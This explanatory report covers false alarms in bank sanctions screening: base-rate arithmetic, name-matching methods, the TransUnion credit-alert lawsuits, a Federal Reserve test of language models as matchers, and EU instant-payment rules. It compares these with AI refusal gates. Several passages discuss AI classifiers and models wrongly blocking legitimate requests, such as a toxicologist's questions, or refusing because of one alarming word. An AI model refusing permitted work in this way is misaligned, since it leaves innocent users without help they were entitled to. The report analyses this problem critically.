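# What false positives and de-risking in bank sanctions screening reveal about AI refusal gates

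## Screening gates, false alarms and review queues: the terms and the arithmetic

Sanctions screening means checking customers and payments against official lists of people and organisations that the law bans firms from dealing with. The United Nations, the European Union and national governments publish the lists, and banks and other financial firms screen against them, usually with software. Liability is strict, so a bank can break the law by paying someone it doesn't know is listed. Banks therefore set their software to stop anything that looks like a possible match, and most of what it stops is innocent. Some banks have also ended or refused service to a whole category of customers instead of judging each one, a practice known as de-risking.

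Developers of AI models now screen requests in a similar way. A refusal gate is any mechanism that stops or diverts a request to an AI system because it resembles one the developer prohibits. It may stop a toxicologist's question about a toxin or a network administrator's question about a piece of malicious code. Banks have used their gates for much longer, and supervisors have tested them, so the banking record is an obvious place to look for how an AI gate will affect innocent users. The arithmetic is the same for both, but banks and AI developers tend to report it in incompatible ways.

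### How a bank screens a payment

*Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), published by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen large banks, treats screening as comparing one piece of text with another. Suppose a company in Lyon pays a supplier in Dubai. The company's bank already holds the official sanctions lists, often supplied by a vendor and supplemented with names the bank has added. Before the bank commits to moving the money, its software extracts the text that is useful for screening, which excludes amounts and dates but includes the names and addresses of the payer and payee, the banks along the route, any ship, and whatever the customer typed in the free-text field.

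The software compares this text with the entries on the lists and gives each pair a match score, commonly from 0 to 100. An exact comparison would miss too many matches, because spellings vary when names are transliterated and clerks make typing errors. Banks therefore use fuzzy matching, which gives high scores to names that merely look or sound alike. If a score reaches the bank's threshold, the software raises an alert. An alert is any case that the gate has flagged, whether or not the suspicion is right.

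The payment now waits in a review queue until a person, or a second automated system, decides on it. A reviewer compares dates of birth, nationalities and addresses. If the resemblance is a coincidence, the reviewer releases the payment. If the match is true, the bank blocks the payment or freezes the money, and reports it. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 47% of firms resolve payment alerts within one working day on average, and around a fifth take three to five days.

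In customer screening, banks run the same comparison on their customer files when an account opens and at intervals afterwards. The error figures often differ from those for payment screening.

### How a developer gates an AI request

An AI developer has a policy describing the kinds of help its model must not give, rather than a list of forbidden names, so the gate has to judge whether a text falls under the policy. The gate can make this judgment at several points. A classifier, which is a smaller automated system that labels text as allowed or blocked, may read the request before the model answers. The model may also be trained to refuse certain requests. A classifier may also read the answer as the model produces it and cut it off. Like the bank's name matcher, a classifier typically produces a score, and the developer picks the threshold.

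A flagged request then leads to either a block or a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Some developers also send flags, or patterns of flags, to an account review, where staff or another automated system checks the user's activity and may warn the user or suspend the account.

The big difference for an innocent person is that a bank's alert is a pause before a decision, while an AI block is usually the decision itself. Any later review of the block comes long after the conversation has ended. A bank's errors are also easier to identify. The supplier in Dubai either is the man on the list or he isn't, and a date of birth will often settle it. The same question about a toxin can be harmless from one sender and dangerous from another, so even counting an AI gate's errors takes judgement.

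### The base-rate formula

The base rate, b, is the share of all cases that are genuinely prohibited. A miss is a genuine case that the gate lets through, and the miss rate, m, is the share of genuine cases that it lets through. The false positive rate, f, is the share of innocent cases that the gate flags. Together these fix the false share of alerts, which is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be innocent:

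false share of alerts = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + (1 − m)b]

The numerator is the innocent cases flagged. The denominator adds the genuine cases caught.

Suppose a gate screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 10 are prohibited. It catches 9 of the 10 and also flags 1% of the other 999,990, which adds about 10,000 false alerts. Reviewers therefore face about 10,009 alerts, of which 99.9% are false.

This gate is decent by ordinary standards, giving the right answer on 99% of innocent payments and 90% of prohibited ones. Yet fewer than one in a thousand of its alerts is a real case. *Secondary Sanctions Screening Whitepaper* (2026), from the consultancy Davies Group, puts the time an analyst typically spends on an alert at 5 to 20 minutes. At that pace, it takes roughly 830 to 3,300 hours to review the queue and find the nine prohibited payments in it.

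The low base rate produces this result. If one payment in a thousand were prohibited, the same gate would catch 900 of the 1,000 prohibited payments in a million and wrongly flag 9,990 legitimate ones. The share of flags that are false would drop to 92%.

### Moving the threshold and improving the matcher

A bank that is unhappy with its error figures can move the threshold or change the matcher, and these have different effects. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, took names from the US sanctions lists, including Havin Bank Limited, and wrote variants of them. Edit distance, a common matching method, counts the letter insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one name into another. Turning "Havin Bank Limited" into "Havin Bank Ltd", which is the same bank, takes four deletions and gives a score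 of 78 out of 100. Turning it into "Haven Bank Limited", an imaginary, unconnected bank, takes one change and gives a score of 94.

At a threshold of 80, the gate stops the innocent bank and lets the listed one through. At 75, it stops both, along with every other name that scores between 75 and 80. At 95, both banks pass. No threshold gets both right, because the innocent bank scores higher than the listed one. Changing the threshold only exchanges misses for false alarms, at a rate that the matcher determines.

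A better matcher changes the scores. Allen and Hatfield replaced conventional fuzzy matching with language models and found, on average, 92% fewer false positives and 11% more true matches than with the best conventional method. The table applies those percentages to the worked example and compares the results with invented numbers for two threshold changes.

| Gate, on 1,000,000 payments with 10 prohibited | Caught | False alarms | False share of alerts |
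|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 10,000 | 99.9% |
| Higher threshold | 7 | 3,000 | 99.8% |
| Lower threshold | 10 | 30,000 | 99.97% |
| Better matcher, using Allen and Hatfield's percentages | 10 | 800 | 98.8% |

The bottom row is an illustration, not a forecast, because half the pairs in Allen and Hatfield's test were true matches, compared with ten in a million in the example. The new matcher spares more than nine in ten of the innocent people whom the old one stopped, but anyone who judges gates by the false share of alerts, shown in the last column, will hardly notice, because that share falls by only about one percentage point.

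A poor matcher can both miss listed names and raise many false alarms. Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial supervisor, found an example when it ran 5,000 listed names through the systems of 19 banks (*In-depth analysis of banks' systems for sanctions screening*, 2024). Payment screening caught 96.1% of names spelled as on the lists and 88.4% of names with altered spelling. The weakest payment system caught only 57.8% of the correctly spelled names, and false alerts still made up 39.6% of its hits, against an average of 9.3%. A high threshold alone would not explain those misses, because it would also have kept false alarms low.

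Most systems struggle to catch altered names. FIN-FSA's *Thematic review concerning sanctions screening* (2026), from the Finnish supervisor, covered 17 firms and rated only five of them good at catching altered names in payments. Lowering the match threshold can catch more of these names, but it also raises more alerts. Latvijas Banka's *Guidelines for establishing and maintaining effective sanctions screening system* (2024), from Latvia's central bank, describes an institution that loosened its matching for this purpose without working out how many more alerts this would create. The staff could not keep up and closed alerts as false without investigating them properly. A genuine match that the old setting would have missed could now raise an alert and still be dismissed by a reviewer.

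### The denominator problem

Banks and their suppliers usually report errors per alert, while AI developers report them per request, per session or per user. Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Fable 5, for example, are per session. In the worked example, 99.9% of the gate's alerts are false, and the gate flags 1% of innocent payments. Someone who compared the bank's 99.9% with a developer's 1% would conclude that the bank's gate was a hundred times worse, when the two could be equally good.

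Vendors use the term "false positive rate" loosely, which adds to the confusion. LSEG's *False Positives*, a glossary page from a large financial data vendor, defines it as false positives divided by all legitimate transactions. Facctum's *Sanctions Screening Accuracy Report 2026*, from a vendor of screening software, gives a "false positive rate" of 85 to 95% for name screening. On LSEG's definition, banks would be flagging roughly nine out of every ten innocent customers, so Facctum must mean the share of alerts that are false.

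Supervisors' figures also depend on what is being counted. The FCA reports that 90% of alerts raised in its tests with exactly spelled names identified the right sanctioned party. This is not a catch rate, because it excludes listed names that raised no alert. In the Swedish tests, a single hit could set off several alerts, 6.4 on average for correctly spelled names in payment screening, so a rate per alert has a different denominator from a rate per case flagged.

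A low error rate per request can still leave many users wrongly blocked, because each user makes many requests. Suppose a gate wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. If the errors are independent, a user who makes 50 harmless requests has about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.999^50). Over 500 requests, the chance is about 39% (1 − 0.999^500). A developer could truthfully publish any of these three percentages for the same gate, and a per-session figure means little without the number of requests in the session.

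Independence is also a generous assumption, because wrongful blocks can cluster on certain users, such as a toxicologist who asks about toxins all day. Suppose the same 0.1% average comes from a gate that wrongly blocks one in ten requests from 1% of users and none from the other 99%. Then only about 1% of users meet a wrongful block within 50 requests, instead of 5%, but each of them loses around five of the 50. Those users have a much worse product, even though the average per request is the same in both cases.

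Bank customers who share a name with a listed person can trigger a false alert with every transfer. Banks use whitelists to suppress alerts that reviewers have already found to be false. The closest AI equivalent is a verified access programme, which loosens a gate for users who prove their identity or profession. Whitelists carry a risk of their own, and Latvijas Banka gives the example of a bank that never rechecks its whitelist against new sanctions and so may keep approving transfers for someone who has since been sanctioned.

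### How good is the 90 to 95% figure?

People in the industry often say that 90 to 95% of sanctions alerts are false. Davies Group states this as fact in a paper about running a second automated check on the alerts from the first. Facctum gives 85 to 95% as an "estimated range". For payments, the official evidence suggests that these figures are too low, although one would expect consultancies and software vendors to overstate them because they make money from reducing false alarms.

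Supervisors have published some of the figures needed for the calculation, but rarely a true false positive rate, which has to be measured on innocent names. Sweden's Finansinspektionen measured one by running 200 unlisted people and firms through banks' systems, which flagged an average of 4.9% of them in customer screening and 6.0% in payment screening. One bank, whose settings also checked other lists, flagged 51.5% in customer screening, and leaving it out would roughly halve the customer-screening average. These percentages don't scale up to a national count of false alarms, because the 200 test names don't represent a day's traffic, but they are still useful for checking the industry's claim. With the Swedish payment figures in the formula (6.0% of innocent names flagged, 96.1% of listed names caught), a false share of 95% requires that about one payment in 300 involve a sanctioned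 party.

That is very hard to believe of an ordinary bank. The FCA found that 95% of the UK firms that screen had not identified a single true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had not identified one in their payments. Unless those firms overlooked genuine cases, 100% of their alerts were false, and better software could not have lowered that share. The European Commission's *Instant Payments* (2022) gives the one official figure that comes close to a false share of alerts, and it is also far above the vendors' range: 99.8% of the cross-border instant payments rejected in screening were rejected wrongly. That is 499 wrongful rejections for each correct one, where 95% would mean 19.

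True matches do occur, but mostly at a few firms. The FCA's *Financial Crime* (2021) counted 5,438 in payments for 2019/20 across all reporting firms, and five firms supplied over 90% of them. The FCA published no alert totals, so nobody can calculate the national share of alerts that were false. At those five firms, the share may well have been 95% or lower. A single percentage for "banks" averages a handful of institutions that regularly find sanctioned parties with a great many that have reviewed alerts for years and found none.

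## Matching names: TransUnion's sanctions alerts and the Federal Reserve's test of language models

Banks usually have staff to clear false sanctions alerts. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, began selling sanctions alerts in 2002 but did not check any of them before printing them on credit reports. It left car dealers, landlords and lenders to work out whether the alerts were right. Two of the people it flagged sued TransUnion, and the judgments describe in unusual detail how its name matching went wrong and how much the company knew.

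### Sanctions alerts on credit reports

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a sanctions list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and American law generally forbids businesses to deal with anyone on it. Wilful violations can bring prison terms and fines in the millions of dollars. TransUnion sold OFAC Advisor as an easy way to comply. When a dealer ordered a credit check on a buyer, the page with the results would also show an alert if the buyer's name matched one on the list.

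TransUnion's matching software compared only first and last names, according to *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It also counted similar names as matches, so "Cortez" matched "Cortes". TransUnion was more careful with tax liens and bankruptcies, which it added to someone's report only after checking at least one more identifier, such as an address or a date of birth.

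In March 2005, Sandra Cortez, who was 60, was trying to buy a car in Colorado when a TransUnion report matched her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, a 33-year-old woman on the Treasury's sanctions list. Cortez had never left the United States and had a very good credit score. The Third Circuit's *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010) recounts that the dealership's finance manager had never seen such an alert. He called a regional director, looked up the Treasury's list, asked Cortez whether she had ever lived abroad, and told her he would have to check with the FBI. The dealership had her keys and her down payment. That evening it decided that she "probably" was not the listed woman and let her have the car. She later estimated that she had spent six and a half hours there.

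Getting the alert off her file took far longer. Cortez asked TransUnion four times. Its staff told her that her report contained no alert, which was true of the copy she could see, because TransUnion left the alerts off consumers' copies. A form letter warned that the company would treat her request as frivolous unless she named the account she was disputing. In May 2005 TransUnion wrote that the disputed information did not appear on her report. In June the dealership pulled the report again and the alert was still there. A landlord received the alert a year later. TransUnion had a policy of never reinvestigating a disputed sanctions alert.

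At trial, TransUnion said it matched on names because a name is the only detail every entry on the list has, while some entries lack a birth date or an address. That is a good reason not to require a matching birth date every time, but it hardly justifies ignoring the date when the list gives one, as it did for Cortes Quintero. The jury awarded Cortez $50,000 in damages and $750,000 in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $100,000, and added a handwritten note urging TransUnion to overhaul its business practices. The Third Circuit upheld the result in August 2010. It rejected the argument that "match" only meant "possible match" and found that the jury could reasonably conclude that TransUnion should have compared birth dates.

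By then TransUnion had solved Cortez's own problem by blocking the alert for anyone named Sandra Cortez. Because this whitelisted the name, it would also have suppressed the alert for a sanctioned Sandra Cortez.

### Ninety per cent fewer false alarms, and thousands still flagged

After the ruling, TransUnion changed the wording of its alerts from "match" to "potential match" and began to require that first and last names match exactly. The Ninth Circuit reports that the matching changes cut the "false-positive rate" from about 5% to about 0.5%. The court does not define the term, but it presumably means the share of innocent people flagged. It can hardly mean the share of alerts that were false, because the company could say very little about its true matches.

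Cutting false alerts by nine-tenths is a large improvement, but it still leaves 5,000 for every million people checked. It also does nothing for someone whose name is spelled exactly like a listed one. OFAC's officials had warned TransUnion about false alerts in October 2010. They were still hearing from people the alerts had harmed, and they objected to a product without "rudimentary checks to avoid false positive reporting". TransUnion asked its software vendor for further improvements, which arrived in 2013.

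On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. After they agreed on terms for a car, the dealership ran a credit check, and the salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on "a terrorist list". The salesman had a report that gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976 and the birth dates of the two listed men with whom TransUnion had matched him, one from 1951 and the other from the 1960s. Comparing the dates would have taken seconds and cleared him, but the salesman refused to look into it, and Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name.

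TransUnion's standard contract in Cortez's time forbade dealers to turn anyone away solely because of an alert. Such a clause gives buyers little protection. The salesman risked a penalty if he sold a car to a terrorist, but at worst a lost sale if he refused an innocent man. Unlike a bank's reviewer, he also had no training in telling them apart.

Ramirez called TransUnion, whose staff repeatedly told him that his report had no alert. The company then sent him a copy of the report without the alert and, a day later, a separate letter saying that his name was a potential match. The letter did not explain how to dispute the match. He cancelled a family holiday in Mexico, consulted a lawyer, and got the alert removed.

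In 2012 he sued on behalf of everyone to whom TransUnion had sent such a letter between January and July 2011, a class of 8,185 people. The letter went only to people who had asked for their own credit report, so the class leaves out anyone who was flagged but never asked for one, and nobody has published the total number of people flagged.

The Ninth Circuit notes that TransUnion presented no data showing that any of its matches was correct, and could not confirm a single one. True matches were probably very rare, since TransUnion had sold the product for years and even one would have helped its case before the jury. But there may have been some it never heard about, because it did not follow up its alerts, and a dealer who thought he had found a listed person was supposed to call OFAC. It is more certain that TransUnion had no way to learn its own error rate, because it sold alerts without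 reviewing them.

### Who had been harmed

The jury awarded each member of the class $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million altogether. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages, which brought the total to about $40 million. TransUnion appealed again, arguing that most of the class had suffered no harm.

TransUnion largely won in the U.S. Supreme Court. To claim damages in an American federal court, a person must show a concrete harm, not only that a law was broken. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a majority of five justices to four compared the harm to defamation, the closest traditional wrong, which requires that a damaging statement reach someone other than the person it is about. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 class members to potential creditors during the seven-month period at issue, and those people could sue over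 the inaccurate alerts. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but no creditor had received it in that period. They argued that a creditor might have requested their reports at any moment. The majority answered that a risk which never materialised does not support a claim for damages, although a serious and imminent risk can support a court order to prevent the harm.

Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, thought the violation itself was enough for standing. Congress had given each individual a right to reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy", and TransUnion had broken that duty to every member of the class. He also pointed out that the company had changed little after Cortez and had not started comparing birth dates, middle initials or any other new information.

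The majority itself called the alerts misleading, but its decision was about who could collect damages. It leaves two defensible counts of the people harmed by the same gate over the same months, 8,185 and 1,853. The smaller count excludes anyone whose report went to a lender even a week before or after that period.

### What the software sees in a pair of names

TransUnion's original software treated "Cortez" and "Cortes" as similar. They would also score as similar by edit distance, since one change in six letters gives 1 − 1/6, or 83 out of 100.

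Jaro-Winkler, another common method, counts shared letters and gives extra credit for a shared beginning. It starts with this formula:

Jaro score = [m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m] / 3

Here a and b are the lengths of the two names, and m is the number of letters they share in roughly the same positions. The last term lowers the score when shared letters come in a different order, where t is half the number out of order. "Cortez" and "Cortes" share five of their six letters, all in order, so the Jaro score is (5/6 + 5/6 + 5/5)/3, or 0.889. For each identical opening letter, up to four, the second step adds a tenth of the difference between the Jaro score and 1. The first four letters of these names match, so the score rises by 0.4 × 0.111 to 0.933, or 93 out of 100.

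The bonus makes sense for typing errors, since people tend to get the start of a name right. It is less suited to names from other alphabets. "Gaddafi" and "Qaddafi" are two spellings of one Arabic name that differ only in the first letter, so they get no bonus and score 90. If the difference were in the last letter, they would score 94. Edit distance gives 86 in both cases.

Full names are harder still, because some people have more names than others. Edit distance gives "Sergio Ramirez" a score of only 45 against "Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre", one of the listed men, because it counts all 17 missing characters. A matcher that relied on this would miss the listed man whenever he left out his other names. Some methods therefore compare whole words. One of them, called token set, finds the words that two names share, scores several combinations of them, and keeps the best score. Since both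 words of "Sergio Ramirez" appear in the listed name, the score is 100. This catches the listed man when he shortens his name, but it also gives a perfect score to every other Sergio Ramirez in America.

This is why common names draw so many alerts. The innocent person's name doesn't merely resemble the listed one. It is the same name, and neither a higher threshold nor a cleverer measure of similarity can separate them. Only another fact can, such as a birth date. (An AI model that refuses a request because of one alarming word, whatever the rest of it says, has a similar problem.)

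Transliterated names draw alerts for a different reason. A name written in Arabic, Russian or Chinese can have several reasonable spellings in the Roman alphabet, and a bank has to accept all of them if it wants to catch the listed person. Accepting more spellings also flags more unrelated people. Allen and Hatfield note that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on OFAC's lists. So people with names from those languages have more listed names to resemble, and the software has to accept looser matches when comparing them.

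### Language models as name matchers

Allen and Hatfield's study of language models, which gave the error reductions used in the worked example above, tested whether a system that knows something about words can do better than one that counts letters. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists, 689 items in all, and compared each with four others:

- an unrelated name or address
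- a near-miss belonging to somebody else
- a variant spelling of the same thing
- an exact copy

That made 2,756 comparisons for each model. For example, "Mellat Insurance Company" should match "Mellat Ins. Co." but not "Mellot Insurance Corp." Similarly, "Via Lorenzo Rocci 14" should match "Via L. Rocci, No. 14" but not "Via Lorenzo Ricci 12". GPT-4o, which was not part of the main test, wrote the variants and near-misses in batches of about 25, and the researchers reviewed them.

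The Federal Reserve's test used a larger and a smaller model from each of the Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova families. All eight models are now old. Each received a few examples and the two strings to compare, and returned a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the strings were to match. Leaving out the examples, or asking the model to reason step by step, made almost no difference.

The language models' improvement over fuzzy matching depended on how good the fuzzy matching was. Allen and Hatfield first used four standard methods on the raw text: edit distance, Jaro-Winkler, token set and a related method that sorts the words before comparing them. They then put the text in lower case, removed punctuation and spelled out abbreviations. Finally, they tried a "weighted ratio", which chooses among several fuzzy methods according to the lengths of the strings. The table gives the larger models'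 results against each, averaged over match thresholds from 80 to 95.

| Compared with | False positives | True matches found |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard methods, raw text | 91% fewer | 40% more |
| Four standard methods, cleaned text | about the same reduction | 17% more |
| Weighted ratio, cleaned text | 92% fewer | 11% more |

The smaller models did nearly as well. They produced 80% fewer false positives than the weighted ratio, the best conventional method overall, and achieved the same gain in true matches.

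Much of the language models' initial lead in finding true matches came from recognizing abbreviations such as "Ltd" for "Limited", which a bank's existing software can also do with a list of abbreviations. Allen and Hatfield's list had 17 entries for company names and 37 for addresses. Such a list can still cause errors, since "St." can mean "Street" or "Saint". The models kept their lead on false positives after the abbreviations were standardized, because a list of abbreviations can't show that Via Rocci and Via Ricci are different streets. That requires distinguishing the differences that matter from those that don't, which the language models seemed able to do.

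The language models' scores were also much more decisive, mostly below 10 for near-misses and above 90 for true variants. The fuzzy methods gave the two groups similar scores on average, which is why moving the threshold helped so little. Raising the threshold from 80 to 95 hardly affected the language models' results, so a bank could choose a high one without losing many true matches. The drawback is that lowering the threshold does little to reduce misses. A bank using a fuzzy matcher can lower the threshold to catch more true matches, but if a language model has scored a sanctioned company at 5, no sensible threshold will catch it.

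### Sending only the doubtful pairs to the model

The larger language models took about 180 seconds on average to compare 400 pairs of names, roughly 25,000 times as long as the fuzzy methods, which took 7 milliseconds. At 0.45 seconds per pair, checking one payee against a list of 10,000 names would take an hour and a quarter.

Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade, in which cheap methods settle the easy cases and the language model sees only the rest. Some AI developers arrange their classifiers in two stages for much the same reason. The cascade works like this:

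1. If the two strings are identical, it returns 100 and stops.
2. Otherwise it calculates the weighted ratio. A result below 45 becomes 0, and a result above 98 becomes 100.
3. Anything in between goes to the language model, whose score is final.

The middle band is for pairs like the Havin Bank variants, which edit distance ranked in the wrong order. Both scored between 45 and 98, and the cascade would send pairs with scores like those to the language model instead of relying on edit distance.

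The cascade cut the larger models' average time by 45%, to about 99 seconds, with virtually no loss of accuracy. With Mistral Large, the fastest of them, it took 49 seconds. The saving could be larger in a real payment system, because half of the test pairs were close calls by design. Almost all real pairs would be plainly different, and the quick first step could dismiss nearly all of them without using the language model.

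The scoring step still makes some final decisions. A sanctioned company whose altered name scores 44 never reaches the model, even if the model would have matched it correctly. Allen and Hatfield chose the limits of 45 and 98 by comparing scores with the correct answers, and they suggest that banks do the same with their own past cases. A bank that has rarely found a true match will have little evidence for setting the lower limit.

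Half a second is far longer than a few microseconds, but it is negligible next to the 5 to 20 minutes that Davies Group says an analyst takes to clear an alert. Allen and Hatfield did not measure how much review time the models would save. If the reduction in false positives held up in practice, the time saved could easily outweigh the extra computing time.

### Easier pairs than a bank would see

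The gains would probably be smaller in a real bank. A language model wrote the near-matches, which may make them easier for other language models to classify. Testing with a different model reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. The study also used prepared pairs rather than live payments, which can contain misplaced fields, incomplete addresses and deliberate disguises, and it didn't search the full sanctions list for each payment.

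The names were also comparatively easy. Allen and Hatfield chose them from ten countries whose languages they felt able to check, all written in the Roman alphabet: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They left out personal names because OFAC's lists contain so many transliterations of them. So the study has no results for the names that probably cause the most trouble, those of people from Russia, China and the Middle East.

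A better name matcher would not have helped Ramirez either, because a language model asked to compare "Sergio Ramirez" with "Sergio Ramirez" ought to return 100. TransUnion left birth dates out of the comparison, and a very simple program would have cleared him if it had included them. Language models have an advantage in cases like Rocci and Ricci, where the text itself contains the clue.

### Sanctioned parties that got through

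TransUnion's exact-match rule flagged thousands of innocent people, and it would also have missed any listed person whose name differed from the list by one letter. The courts had no reason to ask whether it missed anyone this way, but regulators have penalised other companies for this kind of miss.

One of them was Apple, which agreed to pay $466,912 over its dealings with SIS d.o.o., according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2019). SIS was a Slovenian software company on OFAC's sanctions list that sold apps through Apple's App Store. On the day OFAC listed SIS in February 2015, Apple checked its developers against the new entries. Apple had recorded the company as "SIS DOO", and OFAC says the screening tool failed to match this with "SIS d.o.o.".

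Edit distance gives the pair a score of only 40 if it counts full stops and treats capital and lower-case letters as different characters. The first two steps of Allen and Hatfield's clean-up, converting names to lower case and removing punctuation, are simple and make the two names identical.

Apple also had other ways to spot the company. Its address in Apple's records matched the one on the sanctions list, according to the Report on Supply Chain Compliance (2020), a trade newsletter. The owner was on the list too. Apple had his name, but in an "account administrator" field that it did not screen, according to *Apple's Lesson*, by the law firm Fox Rothschild. Apple made 47 payments to SIS, according to *Denied Party Screening Software Lapse*, by the law firm McGinnis Lochridge.

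TransUnion flagged an innocent man and Apple paid a sanctioned company because each ignored a detail it already had on file, a birth date at TransUnion and an address at Apple. Using those details would have reduced false matches at TransUnion and missed matches at Apple without increasing the opposite error, which changing the match threshold cannot do.

The British case involved a harder spelling problem. In February 2023 a man under UK sanctions used a British passport to open an account at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland. Financial Reporter's *Bank of Scotland fined £160,000 for breaching UK's Russia sanctions* identifies him as Ovsyannikov, a former governor of Sevastopol who later received a 40-month prison sentence for money laundering and breaching sanctions. According to *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), the penalty notice from Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation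 (OFSI), the passport differed from the UK sanctions list in three ways: the forename had one letter changed and one added, the surname had one letter changed, and the middle name was missing. The letter changes were common in English spellings of Russian names, but the bank's sanctions screening raised no alert.

Suppose the sanctions list has "Dmitry Vladimirovich Solovyov" and the passport has "Dmitrii Soloviov". Edit distance scores the pair at 52. Leaving out the middle name raises the score to 81, which is still below many thresholds. A bank could lower its threshold enough to catch him, but it would then also stop many other people with Russian names.

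The bank could also have added the other spelling, which it already had, to its list. Its separate screening for politically exposed persons (people who hold or have held prominent public positions) used a commercial list that included the passport's version of the name, and it raised an alert the day after the account opened. The bank had not used a commercial list to improve its sanctions screening, and OFSI counted that against it. Adding a known spelling is much more precise than loosening the match for everybody, although each new entry will bring some false alarms.

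The alert then waited thirteen days for a reviewer. News coverage showed that the customer had been under sanctions, but the reviewer wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had removed him from their lists, when only the EU had. The bank had no explicit instruction to send every possible sanctions connection to its specialists. On 24 February, while investigating a related account, it discovered who he was. It reported itself to OFSI, which halved the penalty from £320,000 to £160,000 in return. OFSI says in *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), a blog post for other firms, that it considers weaknesses in escalation and training as well as in screening.

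That makes sense because £75,000 of the £76,000 the account received arrived between 20 and 24 February, after the reviewer had started looking at the file.

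## Instant euro payments: why the EU stopped screening each transfer

A reviewer took thirteen days to reach the Halifax alert. An ordinary credit transfer can take until the end of the next business day, but an instant euro payment has to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour of any day, which leaves no time for a person to review an alert.

European payment firms launched a common scheme for instant euro payments in November 2017. Four years later, only 11% of euro credit transfers were instant. The European Commission considered this too low and named false sanctions alerts as one of four causes. In response, the EU has forbidden banks since January 2025 to check the payer and payee against its sanctions list during an instant transfer.

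### Why an alert became a rejection

EU law prohibits banks from paying anyone on the sanctions list, but it did not use to specify how banks should check. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) describes two methods for domestic instant payments. In some countries, banks compared their own customer files with the list, usually every day, and then let the payments through. In almost half of the member states, they screened each payment instead. For every instant payment between countries, the payer's bank compared both parties' names with the list, and then the payee's bank did the same.

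When screening software flags a regular transfer, a reviewer has time to clear it. Nobody can review an instant payment in ten seconds, so banks rejected every one they flagged or, at best, sent the money as a regular transfer. Even if a bank used the same software for both, false matches that a reviewer would have cleared now stopped customers' instant payments.

Shops had the most to lose, because a customer at a till can't wait until the next day to find out whether a payment cleared. Cards and cash don't have this problem. Some firms told the Commission that they had delayed offering cross-border instant payments partly because of the rejections.

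### Figures from eleven firms

In 2021 the Commission surveyed the payments industry and received 51 replies, eleven of which gave rejection figures. Over the previous twelve months, these eleven firms had rejected between 0.4% and 9.4% of cross-border instant payments during screening, with an average of 3.5%. The rate for regular transfers was close to 0%.

The European Commission describes these percentages in one place as payments flagged and in another as payments rejected. For instant payments the two are the same. For regular transfers they are very different, and "close to 0%" can only sensibly mean rejections. Banks' software flags plenty of regular transfers too, but reviewers clear nearly all of them in time. (Part of the gap has another cause, since banks in some countries don't screen domestic regular transfers one by one.)

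There were about 15 million cross-border instant payments in euro in 2020, so at the average failure rate of 3.5%, about 525,000 would have failed that year. This is a rough estimate because the average comes from eleven firms of unknown size. If the largest firms had failure rates near 0.4%, the real number could be a small fraction of that.

The firms also supplied the estimate that 99.8% of alerts were false. If that share held at the average rejection rate, banks were correctly stopping about 1,000 payments a year and wrongly stopping about 524,000. But 99.8% is the highest estimate, and 9.4% is likewise the highest rejection rate. The European Commission's public factsheet gave only these two figures, without the bottom of the range or the average. Someone who read only the factsheet could easily have mistaken the worst firm's rejection rate for a typical one.

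The firms wanted relief, so they had a reason to report high error rates. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022), all of them were "very supportive" of common screening rules. Still, the range is believable because it includes the 6.0% average from the Swedish tests of innocent names in payment screening.

### Better software, a later clock or a different check

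The firms told the European Commission that better screening tools and data would reduce false alarms only to a limited extent. They may have been too pessimistic, given the 92% reduction that language models later achieved in the Federal Reserve's test. But even if a bank could repeat that result on live payments, a rejection rate of 3.5% would still be about 0.3%. That is 42,000 failed payments a year at 2020 volumes, which the policy aimed to multiply.

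The Commission also considered ending the double screening, so that only the payer's bank would check the two names. Dropping one check would roughly halve the rejections if the two banks were equally strict and their errors were independent. The reduction would be much smaller if both banks wrongly flagged the same names, which is likely when they use similar software and the same list. The Commission expected "some reduction" but gave no figure.

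A variant of this would have started the ten-second clock only after the payer's bank had finished reviewing any alert. The Commission dismissed it because manual review takes too long for the payment to count as instant.

The EU extended a method that some countries already used for domestic payments, in which each bank checks its own customers instead of each transfer. The reasoning is that every transfer runs between two accounts, and a bank has already checked the holder of each.

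Suppose a man in Madrid shares his name with someone on the sanctions list. His own bank has his date of birth and a copy of his passport, so it can establish that he is someone else before anyone tries to pay him. A bank in Vienna whose customer wants to pay him has little more than his name and account number. Under the old method, the Vienna bank had ten seconds to decide whether he was the person on the list, even though the Madrid bank had already settled this. Every other bank whose customers tried to pay him had to do the same, so if a hundred people sent him money in a year, he could lose a hundred payments. Under the new method, his own bank checks him against the list, and a reviewer there closes one alert.

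Screening customers instead of each transfer can work even if the software is no more accurate on customers than on payments. Most of the gain comes from screening less often, and from doing it when the bank has a passport on file and time to check it.

### What the regulation requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) made this method compulsory. Its main provisions on screening are these:

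- A firm that offers instant transfers must check whether any of its customers is under an EU asset freeze or an EU ban on receiving funds. It must do so at least once every calendar day, and also immediately after any such measure takes effect or changes.
- While an instant transfer is under way, neither bank may check the payer or payee against those measures again.
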